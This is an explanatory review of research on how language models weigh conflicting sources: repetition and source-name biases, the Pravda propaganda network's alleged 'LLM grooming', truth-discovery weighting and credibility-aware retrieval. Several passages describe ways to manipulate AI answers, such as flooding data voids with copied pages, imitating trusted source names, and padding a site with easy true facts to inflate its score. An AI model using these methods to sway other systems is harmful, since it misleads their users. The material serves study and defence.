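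In an invented example, a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table names a source, perhaps because A comes first. The probability rises to 70% when A's table names a government agency and B's names a social media account, so the source preference is 15 percentage points in the agency's favour. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for A that was present without the source names.

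All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models consistently ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of the 13 put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They ranked private people and social media accounts about equally. The models also leaned towards newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, so audience size counted as well as institutional authority. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

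These preferences are reasonable defaults, but nothing in the prompts showed which claim was true. When given the added option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it. OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4% when no sources were named.

Models don't always favor the source they say is more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between claims.

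### Copies count more than sources

Schuster and colleagues then ran three tests in which a government agency and social media accounts made conflicting claims, to separate the effect of a real majority from that of repetition. In one test, two different accounts made the same claim in separate tables. Compared with a single account, this shifted preferences towards the social media claim by an average of 33.9 points, and every model now favoured it.

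In the repetition test, one account's table appeared twice. The second copy came from the same source and should have had no effect, but it shifted preferences by 30.0 points, and every model again favoured the social media claim. When a single table listed two different accounts at the top, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's claim.

Believing two accounts over one agency can be reasonable. If each account multiplies the odds of a claim by 2 and the agency multiplies the odds of the rival claim by 3, two independent accounts should outweigh the agency by 4 to 3. The models' error was that their answers depended on layout. Two accounts that shared a table moved the models only about a fifth as much as one account pasted in twice. The models were mostly responding to how often the text appeared, much as people find a repeated statement easier to believe.

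When an unattributed claim appeared twice and an attributed one appeared once, most models favoured the unattributed claim. If a search returns copies of one news agency story from three websites, a model could therefore give that story far more weight than it deserves.

Software could easily delete identical tables before a model saw them, but reworded copies would be harder to detect. Schuster and colleagues caution against removing repeated information without regard to its source. Deleting every repeated claim would also remove evidence that independent sources agree.

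Telling models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the bias, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, unchanged as a "teacher" and trained another copy as a "student". The student saw some tables twice and learned to give the probabilities that the teacher gave when each table appeared once. The training minimised:

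loss = 0.2 × (student's difference from teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (student's difference from teacher with repetition)

Each difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term penalizes the student for losing its original source preferences, and the second for reacting to copies.

The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government agency's claim competed with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When government agencies competed with social media accounts, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only newspapers and private people, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. However, the researchers tested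 one small model that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and the method may work less well on long, messy web pages.

### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with the names of real news outlets, journals and shops, which have reputations that invented ones lack. In one task, a model saw two versions of a news story with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, strongly favoured certain outlets, and different models often favoured the same ones.

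The two stories agreed with each other, so this wasn't a knowledge conflict. But a research assistant that reads fifty pages and summarises five makes the same kind of choice, and its summary omits any claim that appears only in the other forty-five.

In some cases, the models sensibly treated a source's standing as specific to its field. They chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics shop Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

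The models handled other information about sources less sensibly. When Khan and colleagues hid the sources' names and gave only their credentials, models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to prefer sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more when it chose between stories. Models also reacted differently to an outlet's age when the prompt gave its founding date instead of its age in years.

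Schuster's team found that all 13 of their models leaned towards accounts with more followers. The two studies used mostly different models and gave them different tasks. In one, the models chose which of two contradictory claims was right, and in the other, they chose which of two matching stories was better journalism. Either difference might explain why the findings disagree.

A source's name can also matter more than it should. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit such gaps by creating an identity that resembles a trusted one.

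They also tested real articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted with the names, and they picked right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist label. The label often influenced the choice more than the article did, whether or not the original preference was justified.

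Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to stop them doing so, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist sources. Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

Models form these preferences during training, but simple word counts don't seem to explain them. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared near the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, but the models ranked it low and the other two high.

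### Recognising a bad source and ignoring it

A model can prefer the better of two sources and still repeat claims from a bad one when nothing better is available. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested for both behaviors in the Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test). They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. They labeled each document with a web address or a note that its source was unknown, and told models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

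Models did best when a good source contradicted a bad one. When *Britannica* and the message board 4chan gave different figures, Llama 3.3 70B failed to give *Britannica*'s figure 18.3% of the time and GPT-4o 10.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, failed 1.3% of the time. Error rates were higher when Reddit contradicted *The New York Times*, at 33.8% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for o3.

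In the hardest task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the model was supposed to answer "I don't know". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still repeated 4chan's claims 37.3% of the time and fan fiction's 71.3% of the time. GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini all failed more than 95% of the time. Reasoning at length did not guarantee success, since o3 did slightly worse than Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length. Reasoning seems to have helped most when the model had a better source to compare with the untrustworthy one.

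The remaining task was to write a factual summary from one good and one bad document. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Between 41% and 54% of o3's summaries contained material from 4chan, depending on which good document was used, compared with 20% to 31% of GPT-4o's.

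Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a harmless contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents. This may be because both articles read like news, so their style gave fewer clues about which was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "I don't know" even though, when asked to explain, it said Reuters was the more trustworthy source.

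In the contradiction tasks, an answer that gave both figures counted as wrong, although many users would find it helpful to see both with their sources. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now.

Labelling sources more clearly may not help much by itself. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews Astute RAG, a system that keeps retrieved passages separate from text the model has generated. Labelling where each passage came from raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. A label shows where a passage came from but not how often that source is right, so some researchers supply reliability scores instead.

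### Memory, user and document

In an ordinary conversation, a model's own answer, the user's and a document's may all conflict. Li, Li and colleagues tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and mathematics in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026). They first recorded each model's answers with no outside help, then added a right or wrong claim from a user, a document or both. From this they estimated how much each source multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

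On the common-sense questions, GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly were about 70 times as high if it knew the answer beforehand. A correct claim multiplied the odds by 10.5 if it came from a document and by 7.9 if it came from a user. On the mathematics questions, a version of Llama 3 8B without instruction training depended far more on the claims it was given. Knowing the answer beforehand multiplied its odds by about 8, while a correct claim multiplied them by 50 if it came from a document and by 60 if it came from a user.

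Documents influenced the models more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this pattern. The Llama models relied more on users before it and more on documents after it. But the gap between documents and users almost disappeared when claims were written as natural sentences that fitted the question instead of as bare answers.

Most models were poor at telling true claims from false ones. On average, models that began with a wrong answer accepted a correction 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the source and the question set. Models that began with the right answer kept it when presented with a false claim only 31% to 41% of the time.

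Li and colleagues improved this by training two small models on examples with right, wrong and conflicting claims. Before training, Qwen3-8B kept its correct answers against false claims 18% of the time and accepted true corrections 92% of the time. Afterward, the figures were 67% and 65%. If a model accepted true and false claims at the same rate, the two percentages would add up to about 100. They added up to 110 before training and 132 after, so the model became better at telling true claims from false ones. But part of the change came from the model rejecting more claims in general, including true corrections.

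Misleading context can make a model answer incorrectly even when it seems to know the facts well. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that one Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one series of tests, the context was a conversation in which other AI agents gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell as more of them agreed, but it was markedly higher when even one agent gave the right answer. Attributing false claims to academic papers or well-known news outlets, instead of to friends, also lowered accuracy.

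The model's answers to related questions helped predict which facts it would keep answering correctly. When all the other agents agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy was 81% on facts whose related questions the model answered most reliably and 62% on facts whose related questions it answered least reliably. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy, but asking a model to reconsider its answer helped in nearly every setting. For one group of questions, reconsidering reduced Qwen3's loss of accuracy from 28.8% to 16.0%.

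### The Pravda network

If repetition sways models this easily, someone could try to change their answers by publishing the same claim on many websites. A network of about 150 websites called Pravda may be doing this. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and by one estimate it put out 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The network's claims are therefore popular only in the number of pages that make them, and most of those pages are copies.

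NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in March 2025 that the network was succeeding. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* describes a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's false stories.

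The headline figure combines all three kinds of prompt. The malicious prompts produced 150 answers, so they could in principle account for nearly all of the 151 that repeated a false claim, but other prompts also led chatbots to repeat false claims. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, although he hadn't banned it.

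Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that the media had widely debunked, and five matched obscure details in the network's own stories. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited the network, but only four of those cited it in support of a false claim.

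The two studies used different prompts. Alyukov's team asked neutral yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and used no malicious prompts. They also tested fewer chatbots. Their 5% is probably closer to what someone asking a straightforward question would have encountered, while NewsGuard's 33% also covers prompts that assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

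Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and for not distinguishing answers that flagged a claim as disinformation from answers that repeated it. The second criticism seems only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's scoring rules, a clear refutation counts as a debunk, but an answer that repeats a claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

The studies also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames deliberate flooding of search results and training data, sometimes called "LLM grooming". Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations of the network came in answers to NewsGuard's questions or the ones about obscure details, and none in answers to the three broad questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding had worked in general, citations should have appeared across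 all kinds of question.

That is good evidence that the network hasn't changed chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. It is weaker evidence that flooding doesn't work in general, because a flood of pages would have the most effect where there is little else to find. The researchers acknowledge that someone could target such gaps, but they doubt that the network does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Neither study varied the number of pages that made a claim, so they can't establish whether a chatbot repeated a story because it found many copies or because it found nothing better.

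A newer test suggests that chatbots now usually resist this kind of propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. The researchers asked six popular chatbots, all with web access, 30 questions about 15 false Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the claim was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. That is well above the 48% in NewsGuard's earlier audit, but the new test used different claims and no malicious prompts, so the gap doesn't measure how much chatbots improved.

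NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures included useful context and links, and that the questions weren't typical of what people ask.

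When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

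Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit from asking models to reconsider.

NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. The paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data void explanation, but it is also consistent with flooding, because a propagandist who publishes hundreds of pages on a neglected subject makes questionable sources plentiful. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data, so a few reliable pages on a neglected subject may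 help a lot.

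## Weighting sources by their record of accuracy

A few reliable pages on a neglected subject can help a model only if it gives them more weight than the unreliable pages around them. A source's record of accuracy is a more direct guide to that weight than popularity, institutional authority or expert consensus, and it can conflict with all three.

### The best weights for independent sources

On a yes-or-no question, each independent source that is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of its answer by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source can cast a vote with this weight:

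weight = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other voting rule is right more often if the sources are independent, their accuracies are known and the two answers start out equally likely.

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.41. The first therefore outweighs five sources like the second, which total 2.03, but not six, which total 2.43. Equal votes, as in Condorcet's theorem, are best only when all the sources are equally accurate. A source that is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so its "yes" is evidence for "no".

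Agreement between weaker sources counts for more when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) used the weight ln(*np* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers, and assumed that errors spread evenly among those answers. With ten wrong years to choose from, the 90% source has a weight of 4.50 and the 60% source 2.71. Two of the weaker sources now outweigh the stronger one if they agree, because they would rarely pick the same wrong year by accident. This no longer holds if one copied the other or if both are prone to the same mistake.

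### Truth discovery

Usually nobody knows how accurate the sources are. Truth discovery methods estimate the accuracies and the correct answers together. Suppose five sources say whether each of five bridges opened before 1930:

| Source | Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | Bridge 3 | Bridge 4 | Bridge 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Museum | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
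| Blog A | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Blog B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Blog C | yes | no | no | no | no |

In the first round, every source gets one vote, and the winning answers are yes, no, yes, no and no. The archive, the museum and blog C each match four of these answers, so their estimated accuracy is 80% and their weight is 1.39. Blogs A and B each match three, so their estimated accuracy is 60% and their weight is 0.41.

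In the second round, the sources vote again with these weights. The first four answers stay the same. On bridge 5, the archive and the museum have a total of 2.77 for "yes" and the three blogs have 2.20 for "no", so the answer changes to "yes". The archive and the museum now match all five answers, blog C matches three, and blogs A and B match two. Further rounds change nothing. (An estimated accuracy of 100% would give an infinite weight, so practical methods use gentler formulas or keep the estimates below 100%.)

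*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a retrieval system that weights sources by their estimated accuracy. A language model answers each test question once per source, using only that source's documents, and the system estimates each source's accuracy by comparing the answers. In one simulated case, two sources said that the television series *Shameless* would return for season 8 in November 2018, and a third said November 2017. A majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated that the first two sources were right 26% and 32% of the time and the third 89%. The true figures were 26%, 29% and 86%.

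The researchers also tried the method on real sources, using Google News to check their claims. It estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a second politician, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. These results are encouraging, but Google News may have returned fact-checkers' own articles. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so its 16.5% figure doesn't measure how often the first politician is right overall.

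Truth discovery is circular because it defines accuracy as agreement with answers that the sources themselves chose. The archive and the museum gained weight by agreeing on every bridge, but the museum may have copied the archive. Without the museum, the blogs would outvote the archive three to one on bridge 5. Bridge 4 would be tied, and all the remaining sources would score the same on the other four bridges, so the answer for bridge 5 would stay "no". Copying is more dangerous when the copies form a majority. If three of five sources copy each other, they win every first-round vote and appear 100% accurate.

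### Detecting copies

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), by Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava, describes a way to detect copying between sources, mainly from the mistakes they share. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they will give the same wrong answer to 0.4% of questions. If one copies the other's answer to 80% of questions, that figure rises to about 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by 1.2 and a disagreement divides them by 5.

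The method then reduces the weight of votes from probable copiers. If a source copies 80% of the time, its vote for an answer it shares with the original might count for only a fifth as much as usual. Bloggers who all read the same misleading foundation stone would also look like copiers, but discounting their votes would be roughly right because their errors have a common cause.

Recognising a shared mistake, however, requires knowing which answers are wrong, so copy detection has to run inside the same loop as truth discovery. If the copies win the early votes, the method counts their mistakes as correct and finds little sign of copying.

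### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and her colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to much of the web. They started with 2.8 billion simple claims, about things such as people's nationalities, that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. The programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, and a simpler method would have counted both kinds of mistake against the pages. The researchers therefore estimated both whether each page really made a claim and whether the claim was true. A page's trust score was roughly the average probability that its claims were true.

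Starting from trusted data made the method less circular. The researchers could begin by assuming that every source was 80% accurate, or by checking the sources' facts against Freebase, a collaboratively edited database. On one measure of how well the method separated true facts from false ones, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.44 with the first approach and 0.69 with the second. The second score may be inflated because Freebase also supplied much of the answer key.

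Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, trust scores had almost no relationship with PageRank. The researchers inspected 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust. These results are good evidence that link popularity and accuracy are different things.

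Dong and colleagues could not score most websites, because they had at least five extracted facts for only 5.6 million of 26 million sites. Even five facts are weak evidence, since a source that is right 60% of the time will get all five right about 8% of the time. Some of the facts were also trivial, so a site about Hindi films could earn a high score by repeatedly stating that its films were in Hindi. A site could also score well by copying accurate facts from others, because the researchers had no way to detect copying across billions of pages.

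### Ratings by professionals, crowds and models

People can rate whole sites instead of checking individual facts. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100, and researchers often use these scores as a measure of reliability, as in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). Only 22 of the 100 points depend directly on whether a site repeatedly publishes false content. The rest cover practices such as correcting errors, labelling advertisements and disclosing who owns the site. A site can therefore lose points for not disclosing its owner even if its stories are accurate.

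Another service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates sites on political leaning and on credibility, which it bases on transparency and accuracy. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used these ratings to compare search products and found that 51% of the ratings gave only categories, without full scores. A developer who needs numbers then has to assign one to each category, such as "high".

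*High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single set of scores for 11,520 sites. This agreement makes it less likely that a score reflects one rater's whim, but raters who share the same idea of good journalism could also make the same mistakes.

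Ordinary people can also be surprisingly good at judging which sources to trust. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about many of them, but when the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. Some of the differences were easy to spot, because the sites ranged from mainstream outlets to highly partisan sites and publishers of fabricated stories.

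The crowd was much worse at judging sites when Pennycook and Rand counted only people who had heard of each site. People tended to distrust unfamiliar sites, and most of the bad sites were unfamiliar, so the crowd's ratings partly measured popularity. That distrust helps against a newly created propaganda site, but it would also count against an excellent local newspaper that few people know.

Language models can rate far more sites than people can. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On average, the models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Asking several models instead of one may therefore add little, because they seem to share many errors. Larger models more often declined to rate a site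 for lack of information, while smaller ones made more mistakes.

Yang and Menczer also found that all nine models favoured liberal US outlets by default, relative to the expert ratings. Telling a model to take a partisan role shifted its ratings towards that side. These models are several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

A written assessment can be easier to check than a bare score. *MEDIAREF* (2026) had models write background checks on news sources and two experts grade them. The checks were usually clear and relevant but less often informative or verifiable. One described a source as aligned with "right-leaning perspectives" without naming any, so readers had little to verify.

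### Using scores to rank documents

A retrieval system can use reliability scores to choose which documents the model sees. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated pages 0.30. A government page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45 and ranks above a blog with a similarity of 0.8, which scores 0.40.

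On 10 health questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 of the 50 places to 14), and it rose on two questions. The researchers chose the source scores by judgement, so the scores reflect institutional authority more than track record. They rank sources in much the same order as the preferences Schuster and colleagues found in models without any such scores. The researchers also point out that anyone who could give a misleading page a false source label would bypass the penalty.

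RA-RAG instead selects the four sources with the highest estimated accuracy among those that have relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the amount of text the model processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Another test used nine sources and varied how many were hostile ones that were right only 10% of the time. Majority voting became much less accurate when more than four sources were hostile, but RA-RAG's accuracy held up well.

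### Putting scores in the model's input

Scores can also go into the text that the model reads. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early version called credibility-aware generation. It labelled each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility, based on the document's relevance, its age and the reliability of its source.

Untrained models made limited use of the labels. In the hardest version of a multiple-choice news quiz, three-quarters of the articles were fake. Adding labels raised Llama 2 7B's score from 17.9% to only 21.3%, still below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. The researchers then trained models on about 15,000 labelled examples, many with written explanations of how the documents and their labels led to the right answer. After training, Llama 2 7B scored 44.2% and a Mistral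 model scored 61.3%. The training labels reflected only relevance, so the models had learned something general about using labels.

These gains depended on good labels, since every fake article in the quiz had a low one. On three other sets of questions, replacing a search program's labels with perfect ones raised the trained Llama model's average score by another 14.4 points. A developer might gain more from improving the labels than from training the model further to use them.

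Deleting the low-rated documents had mixed results. On one set of questions that required several documents, ChatGPT scored 40.2% with labels and 32.3% when the researchers deleted the low-rated documents. On questions about recent events, deleting them raised its score from 67.3% to 76.9%. Deletion seems to work best when low-rated documents are mostly outdated or irrelevant, and worst when they contain part of the answer.

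Later systems estimate credibility automatically, with uneven benefits. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports that its scoring method beat hand-written rules by 7.1%. In a small test for *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to assess how trustworthy the documents were before rewriting its answers raised its score only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Changing the model's attention

Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can adjust its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier word affects the next one. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the attention on each document by a credibility score. A version for closed models puts several sets of scores in separate prompts and selects the answer most similar to the others.

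On one set of questions, the attention method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 43.0% to 48.4%, and the prompt method raised it to 50.0%. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about each document's relevance, reached 46.4% alone and 70.7% when combined with the attention method. The results were less consistent for Gemma 7B. The prompt method lowered its score on the same questions from 26.6% to 22.6% but raised it on another set from 48.8% to 70.3%.

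CrEst is circular in the same way as truth discovery. It gives a document a high score if it is close in meaning to the other retrieved documents, so copies raise each other's scores. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, though they think this is rare in practice. It may be more common on neglected subjects, where a propaganda network can supply most of the pages.

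### When the scores are wrong

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how fact-checking models respond when reliability labels change but the evidence doesn't. They gave the models 1,584 claims with labelled evidence, then swapped the "high" and "low" labels. The models nearly always became less confident and asked for more evidence when labels changed to "low", and did the opposite when labels changed to "high". But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models, and up to 50% in another fact-checking model.

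Most of these changes were between a verdict and a finding that there wasn't enough evidence. For example, when two documents from the US immigration agency were labelled "high", one model accepted a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members, but when they were labelled "low", it rated the evidence insufficient. Some verdicts reversed completely. In one case, raising the label on a single Facebook post changed the verdict from "supports" to "refutes", which happened to be correct. The model's confidence was 95% both times.

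Su and colleagues argue that source labels should affect a model's confidence but never its verdict. That seems too strict when two documents contradict each other, because having the better source is then a good reason to favour one side. They reply that most of the verdict reversals in one of their models happened when all the "high" labels were lowered together, which shouldn't favour either side. This is fair, but some sets of evidence could also have included sources rated "medium" or "unknown", which would have gained relative weight because their labels stayed the same.

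Stating the rule in the prompt didn't help. It raised one model's rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because the prompt also advised against committing to a verdict when only low-trust evidence was available. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on each claim with both the original and the swapped labels reduced the rate by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. The same training had no detectable effect on a model twice as large.

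### Gaps in the record

Many important claims are hard to check, so a source's record rests mostly on easy ones. Someone who wanted to exploit this could publish 999 correct birth dates and one false claim about a vaccine. The site would be 99.9% accurate, so the false claim would carry a weight of 6.91, more than three times that of a claim from a source that is right 90% of the time. Hwang and colleagues raise a similar problem with hacked accounts, which can start spreading falsehoods before anyone updates their scores.

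A source with a good record in one field may not be as accurate in another. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) describes a truth discovery method called DART that gives each source a separate score for each field. Separate scores are fairer, but each rests on less evidence. A source with 60 checked claims spread evenly over 12 fields has only five in each. Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage of evidence by combining pages from the same website, but this can give the history page on a city's website credit for the accuracy of the site's traffic notices.

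Kucuk and colleagues also found that language models beat DART and three other methods at resolving contradictory data about books, films and flights. Language models can recognise that "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" are the same author, which most of the older methods can't. They may also have seen some of the answers during training, so the comparison doesn't show that they judged the sources better.

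New sources have no record, and any starting score creates problems. On a yes-or-no question, an assumed accuracy of 50% gives a new source no weight, so an expert's first article would have no effect on the answer. An assumed accuracy of 80% would give it a weight of 1.39, but a propagandist who opened a hundred new websites would get a hundred votes with that weight.

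## Who should set the weights

Somebody has to choose the starting score for a source with no record and decide how much trust an agency loses when it reverses itself without new evidence. The companies that train models now make most of these choices. Governments, professional raters, the public and individual users could each take over some of them.

### Developers

Developers already set source weights through their filters and training, whether or not they mean to. They can also test a change before release and undo it if the answers get worse, which outsiders usually can't do.

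Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long published description of how it wants them to behave. The company wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It expects to write more specific guidelines, for example on weighting search results that differ in reliability, and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely.

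OpenAI's equivalent gives more weight to what other people accept. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and, on topics with several perspectives, to divide attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's due weight. OpenAI doesn't define a reliable source there, or explain what a model should do when the widely accepted view has the weaker evidence.

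OpenAI has revised the document three times since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October it reorganised the guidance around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz reviewed the October changes and judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

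Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025. An early version told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A July version told it to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

These instructions would have called for different responses in March 2020, when the WHO announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. A model following Anthropic's rule should have expressed doubt, because the case data couldn't exclude airborne spread. A model following OpenAI's would have had to weigh a widely accepted view against the thin evidence for it, and could reasonably have led with either. A model following xAI's would have discounted media opinion and searched for dissenters. It might have found the aerosol scientists, but the instructions would have given it little help in telling them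 from people who blamed 5G for the disease.

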